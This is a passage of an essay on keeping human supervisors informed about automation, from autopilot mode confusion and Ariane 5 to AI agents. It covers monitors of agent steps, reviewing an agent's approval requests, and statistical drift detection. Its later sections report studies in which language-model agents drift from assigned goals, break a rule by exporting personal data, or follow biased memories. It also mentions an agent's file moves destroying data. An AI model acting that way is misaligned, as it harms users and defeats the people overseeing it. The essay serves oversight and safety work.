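Checking takes time and money. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a second language model that reviewed the agent's steps after an error, and program code that compared the agent's final answer with the tool outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The monitor's review added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent averaged 11 steps. The monitor also ran on a stronger model than any of the agents, so an operator already using the strongest available model could not copy this setup. A cheaper policy is to check only before commands that cannot be undone. In the Gemini CLI case, this would have meant one check before the first move.

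A check can also confirm a false result. The monitor's code recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. The $32,000 revenue figure would pass this test because it was the correct sum of an incomplete set of rows. *Verified Tool Calls* warns that incomplete checks can similarly accept partial success as complete. But stricter checks can reject a command that worked and trigger a needless retry.

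Even a fairly accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands fail and the sensor detects 95 of them. If it also wrongly reports 1 per cent of the successful commands as failures, it raises 99 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are false. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, which used a language model to judge whether each answer was fabricated, had this problem. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

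Operators can also miss a signal when many alarms sound at once. More than 100 went off in the early stages of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The President's Commission found that the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A properly connected valve light would have been one more signal among these, but it would have directly contradicted the operators' belief.

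A system that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some correct ones. In the silent API experiments, when a quarter of tasks had faults, the guard answered 67 per cent of all tasks, and 3.3 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with about 25 per cent without it. Since 33 per cent of tasks went unanswered and only 25 per cent had faults, at least 8 per cent of all tasks had sound data but received no answer.

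A sensor added for confirmation can create a hazard. The *Mars Polar Lander* had sensors on its legs so that its software could shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors were so sensitive that unfolding the legs during the descent also produced touchdown signals. The software should not have been running yet, but according to Leveson and Thomas, its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software could have ignored touchdown signals until the spacecraft was close enough to the ground for them to be plausible.

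In June 1980, a check on a communication link caused false warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States. To show that its circuits were working, a system continuously sent command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with the number of detected missiles set to 000. A failed computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The military prepared to retaliate before officers contacted the warning sensors directly and learned that they had detected nothing. Three days later it happened again. Engineers then removed the missile count from the test message, so that it reported only the state of the communication system.

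## Keeping a human supervisor's understanding current

Confirming each command does not keep a supervisor informed about automation that also acts on its own. Leveson points out that a person supervising automation needs two process models, one of the controlled process and one of the automation. A pilot has to know where the aircraft is and what the autopilot will do next. The second model is harder to keep current, because the autopilot's state is a set of software settings and the pilot sees only what the displays show of it.

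### How supervisors lose track

A mode is one of several mutually exclusive ways a machine can behave. For example, typing in a word processor inserts letters in one mode and replaces existing ones in another. Mode confusion occurs when the active mode differs from the mode in the supervisor's process model.

Early automation changed modes only when the operator acted. People tend to check the result of an action they have just taken, so operators caught most mode errors quickly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this changed as autopilots gained more modes and began to switch between them automatically. An autopilot may change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when the pilot's settings would put the aircraft into an unsafe state. The typical mistake is then failing to intervene, and the pilot has done nothing that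 would prompt a check.

A supervisor's understanding is harder to keep current when a display shows a setting but not the behaviour it will produce. Leveson recounts the probable cause of an Airbus A320 crash into a mountain. The crew had chosen a mode in which they entered the angle of descent. They may then have pressed a button to follow a new heading, which also switched the vertical mode to one in which they entered a rate of descent. When they entered "33" for an angle of 3.3 degrees, the automation treated it as 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have meant a descent of only about 880 feet per minute.

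A simulator experiment suggests that other crews could easily have missed the same error. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode during an approach, and the aircraft sank rapidly below its intended path. Of the 12 pilots tested, 10 did not notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off the path.

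Long uneventful periods also weaken the supervisor's model, because nothing happens that would correct it. *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) reports a study which found that pilots' minds tend to wander when flights go smoothly. Some A320 pilots told researchers that they no longer scanned their instruments in a fixed pattern. They looked where they expected something to change and could neglect the other readings for a long time. This saves effort if the pilot's model of the automation is right, but it directs attention away from the readings that would reveal an error in the model.

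### The crash at Bangalore

In 1990, an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in India. The active mode was open descent, rather than the speed mode recommended for an approach. In speed mode, the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the speed the pilots have selected. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft loses height. The automation also ignores any altitude limits the pilots programmed earlier when it is in this mode.

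Leveson lists three ways to activate open descent on the A320. A pilot can pull the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, or pull the speed knob while the aircraft is in expedite mode. The third way, and the suspected one at Bangalore, is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is in altitude acquisition mode, which it enters automatically when it comes within 200 feet of its target altitude. If the target is 5,000 feet, selecting a lower altitude at 5,250 feet does not by itself start an open descent, but doing so at 5,150 feet does, and the engines go to idle.

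The two pilots had also set their flight directors, which display steering cues for following the planned path, differently. The pilot flying had switched his off and assumed that his colleague would do the same. With both off, the aircraft would have been in speed mode. But his colleague left his on, so open descent became active when the pilot selected the lower altitude. Each pilot could see only his own flight director's status, so neither had all the information needed to predict which mode would follow.

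The pilot discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Leveson infers that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target and therefore did not expect a mode change. The display showed the active mode, but he was busy with the approach and had no reason to watch for a change.

### What pilots understood about their autopilots

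Sarter and Woods investigated how common such gaps were among Boeing 737-300 pilots. They focused on the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. First they asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the replies show what kinds of problem occurred but not how often.

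Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the system had dropped a selected rate of climb or descent because that rate was taking the aircraft outside its target speed range. The aircraft's vertical speed could then change sharply. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculated and followed a vertical path. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

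Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews training for the 737-300 and used what they learned to design an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The scenario included routine tasks and rarer situations to test what the pilots understood about the system.

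Most pilots handled the routine tasks well. Before takeoff, each was asked how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, an active autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. When prompted, three of them realised they had missed it, and two were unsure and suggested holding the throttles back by hand. One of the four who included the step did so because he thought it was standard procedure, and did not know the reason for it.

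During the final approach, air traffic control may tell a pilot to turn away from other traffic, which requires leaving the automatic approach mode. Only three pilots could name all three ways to leave that mode, and seven knew none. Later in the approach, the experimenters removed the radio signal that guides the descent. Its indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

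Experience on the aircraft made a major difference in only three tasks, but one group had six pilots, so the study could have missed other differences. Experience may help so little partly because pilots can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods and never discover what they don't know. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The experiment is limited evidence about real flights because the pilots were volunteers and described the aborted takeoff without performing it. A pilot who felt the throttles moving forward might have reacted correctly. But some pilots who could recite the relevant facts in the debriefing had not applied them during the flight. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and a written exam would not detect the problem.

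### Testing a simplified model by hand

No supervisor can keep track of everything a machine does, so every display and manual simplifies. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani give a formal way to check whether a simplification leaves out too much. The check needs a description of the machine, a list of what the user must be able to determine, the display, and the user model, which is the account of the machine given in the manual and training.

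Their example is a vehicle gearbox with three speeds (low, medium and high), which the driver selects by pushing a lever up or down. Within each speed, the gearbox also shifts automatically between torque levels. Low has three levels (L1, L2 and L3), medium has two and high has three, which makes eight states. The driver doesn't need to know the torque level for its own sake, but must always know which speed is engaged and which one the next push of the lever will select. The gearbox starts in L1. Pushing the lever up selects medium from L1 or L2, but high from L3.

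Suppose the display shows only the speed and, according to the manual, pushing up from low selects medium. The check is to pair each machine state with what the driver would believe at that moment.

| Gearbox | Display | Driver expects after pushing up | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| L2 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| L3 | Low | Medium | **High** |

After the push in the last row, the gearbox is in high while the user model has it in medium. Heymann and Degani call such a combination an error state. A manual that listed "medium or high" as the result of pushing up from low would be accurate, but the driver still could not tell which to expect.

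The other kind of mismatch is a blocking state, in which the display shows a change in the machine that the user model does not include. If the designers added a lamp for L3 and the manual did not mention it, the driver would be in a blocking state the first time the lamp came on.

No rewriting of the manual can remove the error while the display stays the same. Let $s$ be a sequence of events in the machine, $\Pi(s)$ the part of it that the user can observe, and $C(s)$ the speed in which the gearbox ends up. A correct user model is possible only if any two sequences that look the same to the user end in the same speed:

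$$\Pi(s) = \Pi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; C(s) = C(s').$$

If the driver pushes the lever up immediately after starting, the gearbox ends in medium. If the gearbox first shifts automatically to L3 and the driver then pushes the lever up, it ends in high. The driver observes the same single push in both cases, so, as with the two tanks that share one gauge, the driver cannot determine the gearbox's state from the available readings.

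A lamp lit only in L3 would solve the problem, provided the manual explained it. The driver would then need to distinguish four conditions (low, low with the lamp lit, medium and high) instead of eight. But if the gearbox moved through L1, L2 and L3 in turn and the lamp came on at the first automatic shift, the lamp would already be lit in L2. The driver would then expect high, but the gearbox would select medium.

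The same reasoning applies to the Bangalore accident. A pilot who has switched off his own flight director and selects a lower altitude in altitude acquisition mode will get speed mode if his colleague's flight director is off and open descent if it is on. He cannot predict which mode he will get unless he can see his colleague's setting. An analyst could have found this problem from a description of the modes.

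Passing the test does not guarantee that the user understands what the machine is doing. The test checks the model in the manual, which may differ from the one in the user's head, and it works only if the user notices when a lamp is lit. Heymann and Degani also assume that the description of the machine is correct, but a software update can make it wrong without changing the display.

### AI systems that change under their users

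Nobody can write a complete list of a language model's states, as they could for a gearbox. The model's behaviour depends on its training and on the instructions the developer adds to each conversation, and the developer can change either without changing the product's name or interface. Users learn from experience where the model makes mistakes, and an update can make this knowledge wrong.

Bansal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019 with experiments in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make the person and AI perform worse as a team. To see how this can happen, suppose a system reads 1,000 forms a day, 800 typed and 200 handwritten, and makes 100 errors, all on handwritten forms. A clerk who has noticed this checks every handwritten form, corrects the errors and accepts the typed forms unchecked, so no errors get through.

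An update then cuts the errors from 100 to 50 a day, with 10 on handwritten forms and 40 on typed ones. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but the clerk still checks only the handwritten forms, so the 40 errors on typed forms now get through. If the developer announces the better accuracy and the clerk stops checking altogether, all 50 errors will get through.

The developer could restrict updates to those that add no errors where users have learned to trust the system. For example, a version that made 70 errors, all on handwritten forms, would be less accurate than one that made 50, but the clerk would catch all 70. However, a user who never checked anything would get 70 errors instead of 50, and different users may have learned to rely on the system for different things. The restriction also makes no sense where the old behaviour was dangerous.

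A single compatibility score can hide the problem. Of the 900 forms that the old version read correctly, the more accurate update could still read 860 correctly, a score of 96 per cent. But all 40 new errors are on forms that the clerk no longer checks. The developer therefore has to find out which outputs users leave unchecked and count new errors there separately.

### Approving an agent's actions

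Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command. The user is then the agent's controller, and the approval is useful only if the user understands what the command will do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decisions may add only the appearance of oversight. In their view, whoever oversees a system needs to understand its inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. They also argue that familiar scales of machine autonomy, which rank systems by who decides and who acts, neglect how well the person understands the situation, and that many failures begin with gaps in that understanding.

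The Therac-25, an older radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, made approval too easy. After an error message, operators could continue the treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times. The messages did not show which errors could be dangerous, and one meant that the dose was either too high or too low, so operators had little basis for treating one interruption differently from the next.

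The approval rate is a poor measure of whether users read the requests they approve. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who reads everything and makes no mistakes approves 99 per cent, and a user who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. Reading time is a slightly better measure, although a person can look at a command for a minute without understanding it. An agent's explanation of the command can also anchor the reviewer's judgement.

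An agent that makes 200 requests a day, each needing 30 seconds of thought, takes up an hour and 40 minutes of the user's time. If the agent asked only before commands that cannot be undone, the user would have more time for each request, but someone would have to identify those commands correctly. The commands that destroyed data in the Gemini CLI case were ordinary file moves, which are easy to class as harmless.

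Some agents also act too fast for anyone to approve each step. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures through limits set in advance or real-time intervention, from oversight, which mostly detects failures and leads to remedies. If a person cannot keep up, the limits have to be in the software before the agent starts. The person can review the agent's actions afterward, but that review comes too late to prevent a deletion.

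### Announcing changes and showing what comes next

At a minimum, Leveson requires the display to show the current mode at all times and to change whenever the mode changes. An announcement is especially important when the supervisor did not order the change, since nothing else would prompt a check. An AI product should therefore show a notice at the point of use when the developer has changed the model or its instructions, and the notice should describe the behaviour that changed. "Accuracy has improved" would have misled the clerk, who needed to know that typed forms now contained errors.

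Bangalore and the simulator studies are evidence that people miss announcements, and they are even more likely to miss the absence of one. Before a Turkish Airlines aircraft crashed at Amsterdam in 2009, the pilots did not notice that an expected mode change had failed to appear. In a nuclear plant, engineers replaced the alarm display with a digital version that performed the same function. The old display's screens went blank when it failed. When the new display failed, its screens froze on the last image, and the operators did not immediately realise that they had no working alarms. A fault should therefore produce its own signal.

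More alarms can also make people less attentive. A US government report on thousands of near accidents recommended disabling an altitude alert on all but a few long flights. Crews had come to rely on the sound and monitored their altitude less closely, so they overshot their target altitude more often. They rarely did so in bad weather, when they were most attentive.

A display of what the automation will do next lets the supervisor compare it with their own expectation before the command takes effect. At Bangalore, when the pilot selected the lower altitude, a preview of "engines to idle" would have conflicted with what he apparently expected. However, Leveson warns that people who see few errors in such predictions may stop making their own predictions. She recommends that decision aids help only on request and not become routine. Explanations carry a similar risk, because a fluent explanation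 can raise trust in a wrong recommendation as easily as in a right one.

A preview is only as accurate as the model it is based on. A preview from Gemini CLI would have repeated the error in the agent's process model, whereas one computed from the disk's actual contents would have shown the coming data loss. Leveson argues more generally that people cannot monitor automation if it is their only source of information.

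Supervisors also have to pass their knowledge on. In one incident that Leveson describes, an air traffic controller took over a sector at a change of shift, gave an instruction to an aircraft and got no answer. The briefing had not mentioned that aircraft, and traffic was light enough for an early transfer to the next sector, so she assumed that her predecessor had already transferred it. When the next controller did not call to ask about it, she took this as confirmation. In fact, the aircraft had lost contact with the ground. The old paper strips for tracking flights had required controllers to mark each aircraft that had checked in, but the electronic version had no standard way of doing so. She marked check-ins by typing a symbol in a comment field, while her predecessor usually relied on his memory or ticked a box. Someone who takes over a half-finished agent task likewise needs a record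 of what the agent has done and which results are still unconfirmed.

### Rehearsing takeovers and testing the supervisor

According to Leveson, people who only watch a system lose skill and confidence, so she recommends keeping them involved in some of the manual work. They also need a safe way to experiment, because operators who lack information will test their guesses on the real system. A coding agent's supervisor might rehearse a takeover by stopping the agent halfway through a task, working out the state of the files without its help and restoring them from a backup.

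Sarter and Woods found that most pilots could already do routine tasks but had not learned the non-routine ones from line experience, which supports rehearsing unusual situations in particular. They recommend training in the transitions between modes and continued practice for experienced pilots. Rehearsal takes time away from productive work, and designers can include only the emergencies they have thought of. It can also build habits that a later software update makes wrong.

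Asking supervisors how well they understand a system is not an adequate substitute for testing them. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots that Sarter and Woods cite, only about 20 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. The simulator revealed more gaps than those answers would suggest, though in different pilots and a different aircraft. A better method is to pause a simulation just before a change, ask the supervisor what the automation will do next, and compare the answer with what happens. This does not require a complete description of the machine, so it also works for an AI system.

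An organisation can test the people who approve an agent's commands by planting harmful requests among the real ones, set up to have no effect if approved. The share of planted requests a reviewer catches measures the quality of review much more directly than the approval rate does, but a reliable estimate takes many trials. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. Even a reviewer who catches all 30 of 30 could plausibly be missing nearly 10 per cent of harmful requests.

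Planted requests have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. Planting them also makes harmful requests more common than usual, and people tend to check more carefully when they expect to find something, so the test may overstate how well reviewers normally perform. The organisation would have to repeat the test after a significant update to the system, since results from the old version don't show how well reviewers understand the new one.

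## Detecting that the process itself has changed

Leveson, following the ergonomist Jacques Leplat, uses the term asynchronous evolution for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not change to match. The change may be deliberate, such as an update that nobody announces to the supervisor, or a part may wear out. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO, partly because nobody had told the operators about a change to a procedure for its gyroscopes.

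### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one backup. A function in their software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this function keep running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped at the last moment, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

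The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 4 could not reach that limit in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast and passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

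Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the processor's load below 80 per cent and believed that those three were physically limited or had a wide margin. For horizontal velocity, this was true of Ariane 4. The project's partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the measuring units, so the supplier did not test the units against it. Full-flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

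The partners had designed the new trajectory themselves, so they did not need a statistical test to detect this change. They needed a record linking the unprotected variable to the trajectory that made it safe, so that someone would recheck the variable when the trajectory changed.

Pacemakers are a harder case, because the change happened outside the manufacturer's control. According to Leveson, the original hazard analysis assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began to use the devices in children. The pacemaker itself had not changed, and there was no engineering project in which someone might have reviewed the assumption. The manufacturer could learn of the change only from feedback about who was receiving the device.

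### Three causes of the same rise in errors

For a system that learns from examples, it helps to separate three kinds of change. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the right answer and $f(x)$ the system's answer. The error rate is

$$E = \sum_x P(x)\,\Pr\big(f(x) \ne y \mid x\big),$$

where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs. The inputs can change, the relation between inputs and right answers can change, or the system $f$ can change.

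Suppose a clinic uses a program to sort 10,000 patient messages a day into urgent and routine. Nine-tenths of the messages concern adults, and the program gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The rest concern children, and it gets 11 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2$ per cent.

If the clinic takes over a children's practice and the share of messages about children rises to 30 per cent, the error rate becomes $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 11 = 4$ per cent, even though the program is no worse at either kind of message. A new infection that makes a mild cough urgent could also double the error rate, even if the messages and the program's answers stayed the same. So could an update from the vendor that makes the program worse at reading messages about adults.

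| What changed | Can the clinic see it without knowing the right answers? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Recent messages with those from the period of testing |
| Relation between inputs and right answers | Generally not | The program's answers with a nurse's |
| The program | Yes | Old and new answers to the same saved messages |

The difference in speed can be large. In a batch of 100 messages, about 10 would normally concern children, give or take 3. After the takeover about 30 would, so the clinic could notice the change within 15 minutes. However, many changes in the inputs are harmless, and comparing inputs does not show whether the error rate has risen. Replaying saved messages reveals that the program has changed, but only tests it on the old mix of cases.

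A change in the relation between inputs and right answers sometimes also affects the inputs themselves, as when a new infection brings more messages about coughs. If it doesn't, somebody has to work out the right answers independently, using current medical guidance, to detect the change. A nurse who still follows the old guidance would mark the program's outdated answers as correct.

### How long a rise in errors takes to show

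Nurses at the clinic check 100 randomly chosen messages a day. The clinic wants to detect a rise in the error rate from $p_0 = 2$ per cent to $p_1 = 4$ per cent. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. For a one-sided test on a fixed number of cases, the bell curve gives factors of 1.645 and 0.842 for those two percentages, and the number of cases is

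$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390.$$

The clinic would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more errors among the 390, compared with about 8 expected at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Checking that many takes about four days, during which the program makes 200 extra errors a day, or about 780 in total. The test misses the rise one time in five, and the clinic then has to check another block, so on average detection takes nearly five days and the program makes about 975 extra errors.

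A smaller rise in the error rate leads to more extra errors before it is detected. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent takes about 5,200 checked cases, or 52 days, during which the program makes some 2,600 extra errors. If nurses can judge a message only two weeks later, when the patient's diagnosis is known, the delay adds another 2,800 errors for a rise to 4 per cent.

Looking at the results every day and stopping as soon as they seem bad would speed up detection, but it would also give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. A sequential test allows for this. In the version called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", the clinic keeps a running score $S$ and updates it after each checked message:

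$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + 34) \text{ after an error}, \qquad S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S - 1) \text{ after a correct answer}.$$

The points reflect the strength of the evidence. An error is twice as likely at an error rate of 4 per cent as at 2 per cent, while a correct answer is only about 2 per cent less likely, so on a logarithmic scale one error counts as much as about 34 correct answers. At the 2 per cent rate the score falls by an average of 0.3 points per message and stays near zero. At 4 per cent it rises by an average of 0.4 points. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long period with few errors does not offset a later increase.

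With an alarm at 190 points, false alarms come about every 83 days on average, similar to the block test's 78. Starting from zero, the score detects the rise to 4 per cent after an average of 3.9 days. That is about a day sooner than the block test and avoids about 200 errors. The advantage is greater if the error rate jumps to 10 per cent, which CUSUM detects in less than a day, while a test that the clinic reads only at the end of each block takes about two and a half days.

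Raising the alarm level by 35 points roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays detection by about 0.9 days. To detect the change much sooner, the clinic would have to check more messages. All these figures hold only if errors occur independently. If errors come in clusters, perhaps because one badly worded form produces many similar messages, false alarms will be more frequent.

Some controllers can check their own predictions without a person supplying the correct answer. A thermostat that predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead can measure the actual temperature ten minutes later and keep a running record of its errors.

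### Monitoring the assumptions behind a safety argument

A rising error rate shows something has gone wrong, but only after errors have occurred. The clinic can act earlier if it records the assumptions that must stay true for the program to be safe enough. Leveson requires engineers to record the assumptions of a hazard analysis in a form others can retrieve later. Her later work on leading indicators turns that record into a monitoring plan. For each assumption, the organisation decides how to keep it true, how to prepare in case it fails, and what observation would show that it is weakening.

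Suppose the clinic will accept an error rate of up to 3 per cent. If the program gets 11 per cent of messages about children wrong and 1 per cent of the others, its overall error rate reaches 3 per cent when 20 per cent of messages are about children. The clinic's plan might include the following entries.

| Assumption | What to monitor | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Most messages concern adults | Daily share of messages about children | Above 20 per cent |
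| The vendor has not changed the program | Answers to 500 saved messages, replayed nightly | More changed answers than random variation explains |
| The definition of "urgent" is current | Notices from the health authority | Any relevant notice |
| The program makes few errors | CUSUM score | 190 points |

In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold. Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, it is tied to a claim in the safety case, the documented argument that a product is acceptably safe. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its software correctly identifies which side of the car was hit in a collision. An indicator for this claim would be the share of collisions in which people reviewing the video disagreed with the software. If that share exceeded the threshold, the claim would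 no longer hold, and the company would have to reconsider every behaviour that relied on it, including pulling over after a side impact.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended keeping similar records. It asked the project to identify all implicit assumptions in the flight code, check the range of every variable, include the trajectory in specifications and tests, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself. It also wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device. If the specification had stated the largest horizontal velocity the software could handle, an engineer could have compared that limit with the planned trajectory.

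The method covers only assumptions that someone has noticed. The developers of the early pacemakers might never have written down "the patient will lie still" because no adult patient had made them think of it. Extra indicators also add false alarms. With 40 independent indicators, each giving a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about a third of days.

### When a system adapts itself

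A self-adaptive system contains an additional controller that changes how the rest of the system works. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extended STPA to such systems. They divide a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors it, analyses the situation, plans a change and carries it out. All four activities use a store of knowledge about the managed part, the environment and the system's goals. They treat this store as a shared process model, which can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

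In the simplest example, a water heater, the managing part chooses among approved settings for the temperature controller, each safe only under certain conditions, such as a particular flow of incoming water. If the managing part is slow to record a change in the flow, it may choose a setting that was safe only for the old flow and overheat the water. Testing each setting under its intended conditions would not reveal this danger, because the error is in the record of which conditions currently apply.

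Another example is an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed to suit its sensors. One sensor slows down, and the managing subsystem receives a correct report, but its stored rule for how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it picks a speed at which the sensors give bad data. Only comparing predicted accuracy with achieved accuracy would reveal the wrong rule.

The depth of the analysis depends on how much an adaptation can affect safety. Diemert and Weber distinguish four types of adaptation: those that do not affect safety functions, those that choose among options that are safe in all conditions, those that choose among options that are safe only in some conditions, and those that use options the system generates and checks while running. Even monitoring can be hazardous, because if the managing part requests measurements too often, it may use up processor time that the main controller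 needs for critical tasks.

The study identified 8 unsafe control actions for the water heater and 45 for the underwater vehicle. This shows that engineers can apply the extended method, but the study did not test whether different analysts would get the same results or whether the method finds more dangers than ordinary STPA.

### How AI agents change over long runs

The behaviour of a language-model agent can change during a task even if nobody alters the model. Each step adds text, including the model's own output, to the context from which the model produces its next step.

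Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured what they call goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles favoured the other goal. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how much less of the budget went to investments that served the assigned goal than in a run without this pressure. With a simple instruction to maximise profit, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Instructing the agent to pursue only profit and ignore emissions reduced drift significantly.

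Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue the other goal temporarily before switching back, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. A further test suggested that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations in that test were not statistically significant.

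Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of this drift may have been a failure to finish correcting the earlier agent's work. In one setting, many models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell the old investments. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over. An organisation that hands a task from one agent to another should therefore check the inherited record, though the experiments do not show how often such handovers would cause trouble in practice.

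Coding agents can also abandon an instruction gradually. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by reusing a stored login check, while comments in the code argued for checking again, which was more secure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted toward greater security, but anyone able to add comments to the code could exploit the same tendency. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a more worrying direction, exporting personal data without anonymising it despite a rule against this. The codebases were small, and the rules forced an artificial choice between two values.

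Other changes begin early and persist. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions and tested 23 models on one long session from the collection. At several points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the measurement would not affect the agent's work. In 17 of the 23 models, answers moved away from the usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale, compared with answers after filler text of the same length. The shift was often present at the first measurement, so a detector that took its baseline from the same session would have missed it. A comparison with a fresh session could reveal it.

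This study measured the style of the answers, not the agent's goals, so an agent that names a favourite language has not necessarily become less safe. When models continued the same task, the long context improved the accuracy of their tool calls, probably because it contained useful information. In ordinary chat without tools, however, it led models to break formatting rules and write longer answers.

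Very long runs may fail suddenly. *Vending-Bench*, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, includes runs of more than 20 million tokens. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was. An average over all runs would hide them, so an operator needs to check each run separately, for example with an alarm for when the agent repeats itself or stops making progress.

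An agent that stores memories or retrains itself carries changes from one task to the next. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. In every model tested, biased memories changed the settings agents chose in their tool calls, even when only a small share of retrieved memories was biased.

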